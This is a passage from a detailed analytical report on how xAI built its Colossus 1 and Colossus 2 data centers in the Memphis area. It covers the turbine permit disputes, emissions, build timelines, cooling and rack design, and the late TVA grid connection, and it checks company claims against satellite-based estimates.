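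xAI had installed 150 megawatts of Megapacks by May 2025, according to the Chamber, which described them as backup for outages and for times when the grid is under strain. In that role the batteries have to run for much longer. When TVA asks for a cut, xAI can switch part of the site to stored power instead of stopping the training job. At full output the Megapacks could replace the entire 150-megawatt grid supply until they run down.

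### The dispute over the turbines

xAI started running the turbines in 2024 without an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues those permits, maintained that temporary turbines did not need one, and officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 26 August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), acting for several Memphis groups, asked the department to check whether the turbines were operating illegally and, if so, to take enforcement action, according to the Daily Memphian (2024).

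The argument was over whether the turbines counted as "nonroad engines", a category that includes construction equipment and small backup generators. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a large stationary source of pollution, but it exempts nonroad engines. The department exempted the turbines because they were temporary.

SELC replied that the law excludes any engine already subject to federal standards for stationary sources. Those standards apply to turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and the smallest turbines at Colossus burned about 60 million. The standards also define a turbine as stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle to make it portable.

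xAI applied on 3 January 2025 for a permit covering 15 permanent turbines, six of which appeared to be running already, according to Pallone. In March, aerial photographs commissioned by SELC showed 35 turbines. Thermal images in April showed more than 30 of them giving off heat, which contradicted the Memphis mayor's account of how many were in use, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Hundreds of people attended a public hearing on 25 April, and everyone who commented opposed the permit.

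Health was the main concern. SELC calculated that the turbines could emit between 1,000 and 2,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make the site one of the largest sources of smog-forming pollution in Memphis, and possibly the largest. Actual emissions depended on how hard xAI ran them. Memphis already exceeded the federal limit for ozone, and the NAACP (2025), the civil rights organization, cited high asthma rates in South Memphis and a cancer risk four times the national average. In late May the NAACP demanded an emergency shutdown, and on 17 June it gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the law requires before a lawsuit.

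The department granted the permit on 2 July 2025. It said xAI had met all applicable rules and would fit the 15 turbines with catalytic equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, the Tri-State Defender reported. xAI said the plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The turbines have a total capacity of nearly 250 megawatts, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, and the permit lets xAI run them around the clock.

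The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group, appealed two weeks later. They argued that the department had issued the wrong kind of permit by treating Colossus as a new, minor source of pollution. They said at least 22 turbines were already running on the day of the decision, 11 of them not covered by the permit. Those 11 alone could emit 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the threshold for a major source. Classifying Colossus as a major source would have brought stricter limits and a fuller study of air quality.

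The county's Air Pollution Control Board voted six to one to end the appeal on 15 December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing. xAI had already removed the temporary turbines, which counted in its favor, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". The department's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the department in several discussions that such turbines needed no permit. SELC objected that the board had dismissed the case without considering the law.

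A month later, the EPA stated in a final rule that it had always regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. That supports SELC's reading of the law and weakens the department's. The department had some basis for its view, since the EPA's regional office had long advised that turbines on a site for less than 364 days fell outside one part of the permit system. The rule came too late to affect the Memphis turbines.

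The exemption saved xAI a lot of time. Its permit took 180 days from application to approval. If the company had applied when it arrived in March 2024 and waited just as long, it could not have started a turbine until September, the month Musk declared the first 100,000 GPUs online. xAI later used temporary turbines again to power Colossus 2, this time across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi (Gaffney, *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*).

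## Colossus 2: from warehouse to first cluster in 2025

xAI bought the building for its second cluster on Friday 7 March 2025, 18 days after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs by Epoch AI's dating. Property records show that several parcels in the 5400 block of Tulane Road passed that day to CTC Properties, a company affiliated with xAI, for almost $80 million, according to the local television station WREG. The address is in Whitehaven, at the southern edge of Memphis near the Mississippi state line.

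### The warehouse on Tulane Road

*xAI Buys Land for Second Memphis Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that xAI got a million-square-foot warehouse and two adjoining sites totaling 100 acres for that price. The warehouse has about a quarter more floor space than the Electrolux factory. Hoodline's *Elon Musk's xAI Expands Memphis Presence with $80M Acquisition* (2025), an AI-assisted summary of the Memphis Business Journal's reporting, identifies the property as the Stateline North development.

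xAI had rented the factory, but this time it bought the building outright. The price was small next to the cost of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of the first cluster at $9.1 billion, so the warehouse and land came to less than 1% of it. Spread over a five-year life, $9.1 billion is about $5 million a day. The property therefore cost as much as 16 days' use of the cluster, while a new shell of that size would have taken many months to build.

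Brent Mayo of xAI said the purchase would keep the company "at the forefront of AI innovation", but he didn't explain why it wanted another existing building. Presumably it was because the approach had already worked with Colossus 1. Data Center Frontier describes xAI's method as filling an industrial shell with standard liquid-cooled racks while crews build the power and cooling. The building can then be fairly ordinary, so a company can choose a warehouse by how easily it can get electricity there. The Tulane Road warehouse was close to a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed the gas turbines for Colossus 2.

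Construction seems to have been cheap as well. An early draft of SpaceX's stock market filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about a quarter of the $11.3 million JLL forecasts for shell and core construction. At that rate, the first cluster would have cost around $570 million before chips. SpaceX later removed the number and now says only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". Without a breakdown, it is hard to know how much of the saving is real, because the $2.7 million may leave out the warehouse purchase or the generating equipment, much of which xAI rents.

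### The build from February to October

Epoch AI dates the first visible work to 28 February 2025, when someone began clearing land next to the warehouse, a week before the sale. xAI may have had early access to the site, or the seller may have been preparing the ground for another building. Counting from the clearing instead of the sale makes the build only seven days longer.

| Date in 2025 | What was visible or recorded | Days since 28 February |
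|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Land clearing beside the warehouse | 0 |
| 7 March | Sale to CTC Properties | 7 |
| July | Some racks inside the building | 123 to 153 |
| 22 August | 119 chillers | 175 |
| 8 September | 121 chillers, batteries connected to the building | 192 |
| 19 October | Batteries apparently complete, turbines apparently connected | 233 |

There is little dated evidence for the spring. The next dated evidence is a post by Musk showing that some racks were in place in July, as Ontiveros and colleagues noted in their September article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. As at Colossus 1, xAI was moving computers in while crews were still working on the systems needed to run them.

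xAI had essentially finished the first cluster's cooling plant by 22 August, 168 days after buying the warehouse. Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers that day and estimated that they could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 on 8 September, only two more, and estimated the same capacity.

The power supply was the last part to be ready. On 8 September several turbines were standing in Southaven, but xAI had not fully connected them. By 19 October they looked connected, with little construction left around them. Ontiveros and colleagues described seven turbines as already operating on 16 September, so xAI may have had part of its supply a month before Epoch AI's October image.

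SemiAnalysis described the build as "from zero to 200MW in six months" and said the same work had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. The six months run from the purchase of a finished warehouse to the arrival of the chillers, and the 200 megawatts are cooling capacity. In the same article, SemiAnalysis said xAI still had to raise money for the GPUs that would fill the site, and expected large-scale training there early in 2026. The article is good evidence that xAI prepared the building quickly, but it doesn't give a date for the first working cluster.

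### Was the first cluster running by 19 October?

SpaceX describes the first cluster as approximately 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean the power of the GPU servers and adds its usual 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. It estimates the cluster's capacity at 278,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI matches this cluster to the October image because the cooling was about the right size and earlier posts by Musk fit the date.

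The cooling and power figures roughly match. Chillers rated for 200 megawatts would be about 16% short if the cluster drew its full 239, but estimates of this kind are often wrong by more than that. The date the GPUs started running is more uncertain, because satellite images can't show it. xAI could have finished connecting the power at any time in the 41 days between the September and October images, and the GPUs could have started later still.

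SpaceX's own measure of capacity, nameplate compute draw, offers a partial check. It counts GPUs as soon as they are installed. The figure was 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025 (Bavto, 2026) and had reached 600 megawatts by 30 September (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, 2026). The rise of about 200 megawatts is very close to the size of the first cluster.

Some of that rise may have come from Colossus 1, however. xAI had added 30,000 GB200s there by 22 July, which would draw about 57 megawatts at the same power per chip. If xAI installed all of them after June, that leaves about 143 megawatts for Colossus 2, enough for about 75,000 GPUs. SpaceX also appears to round these figures to the nearest 100 megawatts, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger than 200 megawatts.

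Even so, the numbers suggest that xAI had installed most of the first cluster by the end of September, which fits with satellite images of the site. The GPUs were probably in the building before all of the power was available, and the cluster could plausibly have started running at scale in mid-October.

### Ninety-one days from what?

SpaceX says xAI brought this cluster online in 91 days, "even faster" than the first one, but doesn't say when the 91 days started or ended. If they ended on 19 October, they started on 20 July.

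By 20 July xAI had owned the warehouse for 135 days. Some racks may already have been inside, since Musk's post dates from that month. Many of the chillers were probably already outside, because installing all 119 in the 33 days to 22 August would have meant adding three or four a day. xAI had also settled where the electricity would come from. CoStar News' *Supercomputer project led by Musk expands Memphis property holdings* (2025) reported on 21 July that the company had paid $10 million for the former Duke Energy site in Southaven.

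Even with an earlier finish, the 91 days would start too late to cover the whole build. If xAI considered the cluster online on 8 September, the 91 days began on 9 June, and if it used 30 September, they began on 1 July. For the 91 days to begin with the purchase of the warehouse, the cluster would have had to be online by 6 June, three months before the September image showed turbines that xAI had not fully connected.

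SpaceX more likely counted from the arrival of the first racks, which would put the start in July and the finish in October. Nvidia had used that starting point when it said Colossus 1 started training in 19 days. SpaceX could also be counting from an internal milestone, such as the day it handed the hall over to the installation crews.

In either case, the 91 days are not comparable with the 122 days for Colossus 1, which are counted from roughly the start of main construction. The table uses the same starting points for both builds. Where Colossus 1 has two figures, the shorter ends with Musk's "online" post and the longer when all of its GPUs reportedly first ran together.

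| Measure | Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | Colossus 2, first cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Company's figure | 122 days | 91 days |
| From first visible site work | 131 or about 155 days | 233 days |
| From first rack | about 61 or 86 days | 91 days, if SpaceX counts from then |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 278,000 |
| H100-equivalents per day since first site work | 763 or about 645 | 1,193 |

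Colossus 2 took longer to build than Colossus 1, measured from either starting point the two builds share. From the first visible work, it took at least 78 days more. But it delivered nearly three times the computing capacity, so xAI added more compute per day. Most of that increase came from the newer chip. The average number of GPUs added per day fell from at least 645 at Colossus 1 to about 470 at Colossus 2.

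The power supply best explains the extra time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and the warehouse already had a roof when xAI bought it. The cooling plant was only slightly behind that schedule, at 168 days, while the turbines looked connected after 226 days. At Colossus 1, xAI could start small with an existing grid connection and trailer-mounted generators beside the building, but most of the power for Colossus 2 had to come from another site across the state line.

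A lab repeating this build should therefore plan on seven to eight months from buying a suitable warehouse, plus the time needed to find one. The 91 days may be a reasonable estimate for the last stage, once the building is nearly ready and the chips have started to arrive.

### More computing in each rack

The original racks at Colossus 1 held separate servers, but a GB200 rack connects all 72 of its GPUs through a fast internal network, so they work much like one large server. The supplier can build and test that internal network in a factory. Crews on site then connect the rack to power, coolant and the network that links it to other racks.

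The 110,000 GB200s in the first cluster fill about 1,530 racks, slightly fewer than the 1,560 that held the first 100,000 H100s. If xAI installed them over 91 days, it averaged 17 racks a day. That is almost exactly the pace of both stages at Colossus 1, if the company's 92-day figure for the second stage is right. xAI apparently didn't install racks any faster in 2025 than in 2024, but each rack held about 2.8 times as much computing capacity.

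However, each rack needs much more power and cooling. SpaceX's figures imply about 137 kilowatts per rack, compared with 83 for the first cluster at Colossus 1. Faults can also be more disruptive, since a problem with a rack's internal network may affect 72 GPUs, whereas a failed server would have disabled eight.

xAI had little time to practice with the new racks. The 420 or so at Colossus 1 were in place by July, when others were already appearing at Colossus 2. Crews could pass on what they had learned, but the two installations must have followed each other closely or overlapped.

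### Cooling with air

The 121 chillers work like large refrigerators. Warm water from the building flows through a heat exchanger, where a refrigerant absorbs the heat and boils. A compressor squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter than the air outside. Fans blow air across coils filled with the vapor, and the vapor gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. The chilled water returns to the building to collect more heat from the racks.

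This suits a fast build because each chiller is a complete machine that a truck can deliver. The two firms estimate that one chiller can remove about 1.65 megawatts of heat, enough for a dozen GB200 racks. Crews can therefore start some racks while still connecting chillers for others, and losing one chiller reduces cooling capacity by less than 1%.

Air-cooled chillers also evaporate no water, unlike cooling towers. Data Center Frontier reports that in Memphis, xAI had proposed to pay for a plant that would treat up to 13 million gallons of wastewater a day, partly so that its cooling would draw less on the local aquifer. With chillers, the first cluster at Colossus 2 did not have to wait for a supply like that. But the chillers' compressors use a lot of electricity, which is a drawback at a site where power was the last thing to arrive.

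xAI had used chillers at Colossus 1 before switching to cooling towers there. At Colossus 2, it kept the chillers and added more. By 13 January 2026, it had also nearly finished a large array of dry coolers, which are banks of fans that release heat without evaporating water.

### Room for more than one cluster

xAI did not intend the first cluster to fill the site. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues suggested four ways the company could expand from 200 megawatts to more than a gigawatt. The warehouse was 40 feet high, so xAI could double the space by adding a second floor. It could also put up a smaller building on the spare land, buy more land, perhaps in Mississippi, or pack the existing floor more densely than usual. They thought two million square feet could be enough for a gigawatt. At that density, the first cluster would take up about 420,000 square feet, less than half of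 the warehouse.

xAI chose to buy. By 30 December it had acquired a building in Southaven that adjoins the site, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025), which still described Colossus 2 as under construction. SpaceX's filing uses the name Colossus II for the Memphis and Southaven data centers together.

The first cluster took longer to build than it might have because xAI was also setting up a power and battery system that it intended to expand for later clusters. Those clusters could use the same site, power lines and crews, and SpaceX says the second came online in less time than the first.

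## The gas power plant in Southaven

When xAI bought the Tulane Road warehouse in March 2025, it had no public plan for powering the site. Two months later, MLGW was still studying how to supply between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts from the grid, and xAI had not submitted a final request, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview. Getting just 150 megawatts to Colossus 1 had taken nine months from MLGW's letter. A grid connection of several hundred megawatts therefore had almost no chance of being ready by July, when the first racks reached Colossus 2.

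Waiting would also have been expensive. Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, Gaffney reports. At that rate, each idle month would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site between $830 million and $1 billion in revenue. The estimate presumably assumes that the owner has paying work for all of its chips, which xAI may not have had in 2025. Still, it explains why companies will pay a lot to get electricity early.

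### Across the state line

xAI could not easily generate the power at the warehouse either. Cleanview found that only a small domestic gas line serves the building. The Greater Memphis Chamber had also said in May that no turbines would go up in Memphis for the project, as Ontiveros and colleagues point out, at a time when residents were fighting the ones at Colossus 1.

In July 2025 an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought the former Duke Energy power plant site at 2875 Stanton Road in Southaven, Mississippi. The site covers 114 acres, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. It still had high-voltage lines running to a nearby TVA gas plant.

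The warehouse is just north of the state line and the power plant is just south of it. A single aerial photograph in the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) shows both. The short distance mattered because xAI sends the electricity to Memphis over medium-voltage lines, which are simpler to build than high-voltage transmission lines but lose too much power to be practical over long distances.

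Moving the turbines to Mississippi also gave xAI a different regulator. The county health department had handled the permits in Memphis, while the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) handled them in Southaven.

### How xAI got turbines without queuing for them

Gas turbine manufacturers have long order queues, so new machines can take years to arrive. xAI avoided most of that wait by renting. Its main supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, owned about 600 megawatts of turbines in September 2025 and was using about 400 of them to supply xAI, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. xAI accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts in Solaris's order book. About 240 of xAI's megawatts were for Colossus 1, and the other 900 were to belong to a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and the rest by xAI.

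Even Solaris did not have enough generators of its own, and it told investors it was meeting demand partly by getting them from other companies for short periods. Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 gigawatts fully operating for xAI only by the second quarter of 2027, so its own deliveries could not explain how fast the Southaven plant grew.

Some of the extra capacity may have come from turbines that had already been built. By December 2025 the site had 12 TM2500s, which are trailer-mounted GE Vernova generators built around an aircraft engine. Nine of them belonged to two older generations that the NAACP believes the manufacturer no longer sells. If that is right, those nine came from existing fleets. Existing turbines can be obtained without waiting in the factory's queue, provided their owners are willing to part with them.

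xAI later moved from renting to buying. On 30 April 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile gas turbines and related equipment, and it had already signed contracts for another $925 million of turbines through 2029, according to Cleanview. (The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* puts the total slightly lower, at $2.8 billion.) Musk also paid $1 billion for APR Energy, a company with its own fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators, according to a headline in ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026). Buying a whole fleet is an expensive way around a queue, but $1 billion is about what Cleanview's estimate implies a gigawatt site could earn in a month.

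For the longer term, Musk confirmed an order for five much larger turbines from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. Together they can produce 1,900 megawatts, more than all the temporary turbines in Southaven.

### From three turbines to 69 in a year

On 25 July 2025 xAI told MDEQ by email that it planned to use portable turbines in Southaven until it had a permit for a permanent plant. MDEQ replied four days later that the portable turbines did not need a permit. The first turbines arrived on 1 August.

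xAI's plans grew quickly. In August its consultant told the state that the company had installed three turbines and intended to have 16. By 10 September the plan was for 18, with a combined capacity of 400.5 megawatts. (The consultant later gave lower ratings that add up to 354.)

| Date | Temporary turbines | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3 | 50 MW |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 354 to 400 MW |
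| February 2026 | 27 | 495 MW |
| Spring 2026 | 46 | 1,000 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | 1,300 MW |
| July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW |

The consultant's emails suggest that the first cluster's power supply was tighter than outside observers thought. Ontiveros and colleagues thought the seven turbines they saw in mid-September could produce 35 megawatts each, or 245 in total. According to the emails, the site was getting seven SMT-130s, a mobile turbine from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines that xAI's consultant rated at 16.5 megawatts. If these were the same seven, they could produce only about 115 megawatts, while the first cluster would need around 310 at full load with typical overhead.

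Thermal photographs from 31 October showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Those nine had a combined rating of about 180 megawatts, enough for a little under 60% of the cluster at full load. Other turbines may have been idle because the cluster did not need them. A few days later the consultant told MDEQ that all the SMT-130s and TM2500s were operating, which would bring the supply to about 365 megawatts. The cluster could therefore have started in mid-October, as satellite images suggest, but the evidence of enough power to run all of it dates from early November.

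The number of turbines grew fastest in 2026, rising from 27 to 59 between satellite images of 9 February and 13 May, or about one more every three days. Cleanview estimated the May figure from the later image. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the regulator also gave the number as 59 in emails.

The July figures are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. Gaffney reports that state regulators counted 69 turbines and that the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. That is ten more turbines than in May, and they would have to average almost 48 megawatts each to account for the added capacity. Most of the known mobile units are half that size or smaller. Cleanview's May estimate may be too low, or xAI may have replaced some small turbines with larger ones.

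The turbines also produced less electricity than their full capacity, because a plant without a grid connection needs spare machines to keep running when others break down or stop for maintenance. For most of this period, Colossus 2 had no significant grid supply, so xAI's turbines had to provide both the power and the reserve.

### Temporary and permanent turbines

The permanent plant that xAI discussed with MDEQ in the summer of 2025 is a set of 41 turbines, separate from the mobile units. The two sets use some of the same technology. The permanent plant's Titan 130 has the same 16.5-megawatt rating as the SMT-130, and Cleanview also lists Titan 130s among the mobile units. They differ mainly in how xAI installs the turbines, how long they can stay and which pollution limits apply.

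| Permanent turbine | Number | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | about 280 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| All | 41 | | about 1,240 MW |

xAI applied for the permanent permit in July 2025, and MDEQ published a draft on 16 January 2026. At a public hearing in Southaven in February, about 30 residents spoke against the turbines, as Rozier reports. The state's permit board approved the plant unanimously on 10 March, about eight months after the application.

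By then xAI had been installing temporary turbines for 221 days. Without them, it would have had to wait until March to start building its own gas plant. According to Cleanview, none of the 41 permanent turbines was in place by mid-May.

SELC appealed the permit in April. One objection was that MDEQ had not made xAI pay for "offsets", meaning cuts in pollution from other sources nearby. The NAACP argued that the state's rules required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal standard for smog. However, the NAACP acknowledged in a February letter that the federal government still classifies DeSoto County, where Southaven is, as meeting the standard, although monitors there have recorded ozone slightly above the limit.

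The board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November 2026, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

### Does a turbine on a trailer need a permit?

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) said the turbines did not need air permits if each one stayed attached to a portable unit, such as a flatbed trailer, and left within 12 months. MDEQ based this on a state rule that lists types of equipment exempt from air permits. It also "implored" xAI to keep emissions low because the county already had poor air, but its letter set no emissions limit.

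Mississippi relied on an exemption for "mobile sources", whereas officials in Memphis had treated the turbines as "nonroad engines". The NAACP replied that "mobile sources" means vehicles and machines such as cars, trains, aircraft and construction equipment, which have their own pollution rules. None of the 15 exemptions on the state's list covers equipment just because it is temporary. Mississippi also has separate standards for permitting temporary sources, which would make little sense if those sources needed no permits.

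Federal rules support the same conclusion. As SELC had argued in Memphis, they count a turbine on a trailer as stationary because, unlike a turbine on an aircraft, it does not move while running. They also set a separate emission limit for turbines that stay in one place for less than 24 months, so a short stay does not exempt a turbine from regulation.

The EPA restated its position in a January 2026 rule, when Southaven had 27 turbines. Mississippi kept the exemption, and the number of turbines more than doubled over the next four months. The Decoder reported that the EPA had found xAI in violation of federal law, but the rule sets out how the agency treats turbines in general.

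The NAACP made three claims against xAI:

- **No state permit.** Mississippi requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of pollution, whatever its size.
- **No major-source permit.** A plant able to emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a stricter federal permit, which involves modeling its effect on the air, consulting the public and installing the best available controls.
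- **Too much toxic pollution.** A plant able to emit 10 tons of formaldehyde a year has to meet special limits and test its emissions.

The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February and sued in April, represented by SELC and another legal group, Earthjustice. In mid-May, it asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines. According to Cleanview, xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

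In June the US Department of Justice sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security, Gaffney reports. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The Pentagon had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer.

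These arguments about the harm from a shutdown could persuade a judge to let the turbines run while the case continues, but they do not show that a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source. xAI's better defense is that it asked the regulator first and received written approval. The NAACP says MDEQ had no power to waive the requirements of a federal law. The NAACP has the stronger case on the wording of the rules, although MDEQ's letter might still persuade a court to reduce any penalty.

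In November 2026, Mississippi alleged that an xAI subsidiary had started building a data center in Southaven without the necessary water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company was cooperating to resolve the problem.

### What the turbines emit

The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. How much they emit depends heavily on their pollution controls. xAI's consultant said that 14 of the first 27 turbines had selective catalytic reduction, a system that converts most of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Their exhaust contained 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. The other 13, which were larger, used simpler methods, such as injecting water to cool the flame,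 and their exhaust contained 25 parts per million.

The NAACP estimated that the 27 turbines would probably emit more than twice as much nitrogen oxides as the largest industrial source in the Memphis area, a chemical plant that reported 743 tons in a year. That would be roughly 1,500 tons or more. The estimate comes from the plaintiffs and depends on how much the turbines run, but it uses emission rates supplied by xAI's consultant. Better figures are hard to get because xAI had no permit and so did not have to monitor emissions as a permitted plant would.

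By comparison, the permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1 allows 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. According to xAI's application, the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants and over 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The permanent plant has about two and a half times the capacity of the first 27 temporary turbines, yet it would emit fewer tons of harmful pollutants in total than the NAACP expected the temporary turbines to emit in nitrogen oxides alone. Most of the difference probably comes from better emission controls. So the exemption gave xAI its power sooner partly by letting it run large turbines without those controls.

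People living nearby had little say in the temporary plant. According to the NAACP, which got the correspondence through public records requests, neither xAI nor MDEQ had publicly announced the plant by February 2026. When the NAACP sued in April, the groups involved believed there were 33 turbines, but MDEQ later confirmed 46. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) used drone and thermal images to show that the turbines were still running after the EPA's January rule.

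Noise has been the most immediate complaint. Gaffney describes a constant drone in the neighborhood beside the plant, like an aircraft that takes off and never leaves. One family told her it kept their children awake at night. xAI put up a $7 million sound wall, but it did little to help.

### The agreement to remove 69 turbines

On 31 July 2026 xAI announced an agreement with MDEQ to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Removal was to start in August and finish by July 2027. xAI also agreed to rearrange electrical equipment to reduce noise, according to ServerNews.

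The timing suggests that the agreement did as much to keep the plant running as to close it. MDEQ had allowed each turbine less than 12 months on the site, and the first ones, which arrived on 1 August 2025, were about to reach that limit. The 27 turbines on the site by December 2025 would also have had to leave by the end of 2026. The new deadline for the last turbine is July 2027, so one of the first to arrive could stay for almost two years.

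Charlie Hoots, a Southaven alderman, criticized the extension when he voted against plans for another xAI data center in September, complaining that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished" (Strebig, *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap*, 2026). The NAACP was not part of the agreement and continued its lawsuit (Begeek, *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027*, 2026).

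The agreement also left xAI short of power. The permanent plant's capacity is 1,240 megawatts, over 500 less than the temporary turbines could produce in July, and xAI was still adding computers. It needed either more gas power or a large grid connection.

### The grid connection

On 20 August 2026, TVA's board approved MZX Tech's request for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), which cites the Memphis Commercial Appeal. xAI would buy directly from TVA instead of through MLGW and pay a new, higher rate for data centers. It would also build the transmission lines and transformers itself, as it had built the substation at Colossus 1.

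Until then, MLGW had supplied less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis campuses combined. Colossus 1 alone could take at least 150, which would leave Colossus 2 with 10 at most. That is enough for lighting and construction but not for a large cluster, so it roughly matches Cleanview's description of Colossus 2 as having no utility power. The combined supply also suggests that Colossus 1 was not yet drawing the 300 megawatts planned for it, even though its second substation looked connected in February.

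Musk posted on Sunday 29 November that xAI was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", and that the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Half a megavolt is 500 kilovolts, which utilities use for their largest transmission lines. A line at a higher voltage needs less current to carry the same power, and a single 500-kilovolt line can deliver a gigawatt.

Voltgrid News was wary of Musk's figure because the TVA board's approval mentioned only "more than 100 megawatts". The board has to vote on any load above 100 megawatts, so the phrase may mean only that xAI's request was big enough to need a vote. It neither confirms nor contradicts Musk's figure.

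TVA soon confirmed the connection on X, writing "Welcome aboard, SpaceX" and adding that the project had "large-scale battery storage on site", according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (1 December 2026). TVA also said the connection should not affect rates or power supplies in Memphis, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*. Focal News says the site is now drawing power from the grid, but the TVA statement it quotes does not confirm this or give an amount of power. Musk wrote only that the link "will provide" power.

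The batteries probably made the connection easier for TVA to accept, as they had at Colossus 1. A satellite image from July showed 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 imply that each Megapack can supply one to two megawatts, so all 720 could supply about 700 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts until they ran down.

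How far on-site generation ran ahead of the grid depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Time until 29 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2025, xAI buys the warehouse | almost 21 months |
| 1 August 2025, first turbines arrive | 16 months |
| 19 October 2025, turbines look connected | just over 13 months |

The 13-month gap is the best measure of the head start because it begins when the turbines could plausibly run the first cluster. The equivalent gap at Colossus 1 was eight months. If TVA is not yet supplying much power, the gap at Colossus 2 is still growing.

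Without turbines, xAI might have waited less than the full 21 months for grid power. It had made no final request to MLGW by May 2025, and it had less reason to hurry once its own plant was running. TVA completed the connection 101 days after its board voted, so an earlier request might have shortened the wait.

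## The January 2026 switch-on and when Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt

On 17 January 2026, 323 days after land clearing began beside the Tulane Road warehouse, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Teslarati reported both statements as fact.

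Epoch AI disagreed, estimating from satellite images that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, Tom's Hardware reported. Musk had said in 2025 that Colossus 2 would eventually hold around 550,000 GPUs (Abdullahi, 2025, *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*). Epoch AI said 350 megawatts could not cool that many GPUs even in winter.

The cooling would have covered little more than a quarter of the chips Musk later described, a mix of 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, the next version of the chip. SpaceX's figures for its clusters work out to about 1.9 kilowatts for each GB200 and 2 kilowatts for each GB300. At those rates, the mix would need about 1,090 megawatts for the servers and 1,240 megawatts of IT power in total.

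The word "operational" in the January post was accurate, though, because xAI had probably been running the first cluster since October or November. Some later accounts, including ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), still give January as the month the site started.

### Estimating cooling from satellite images

With 350 megawatts of cooling, xAI could run about 350 megawatts of computing for any length of time, however many GPUs it had indoors.

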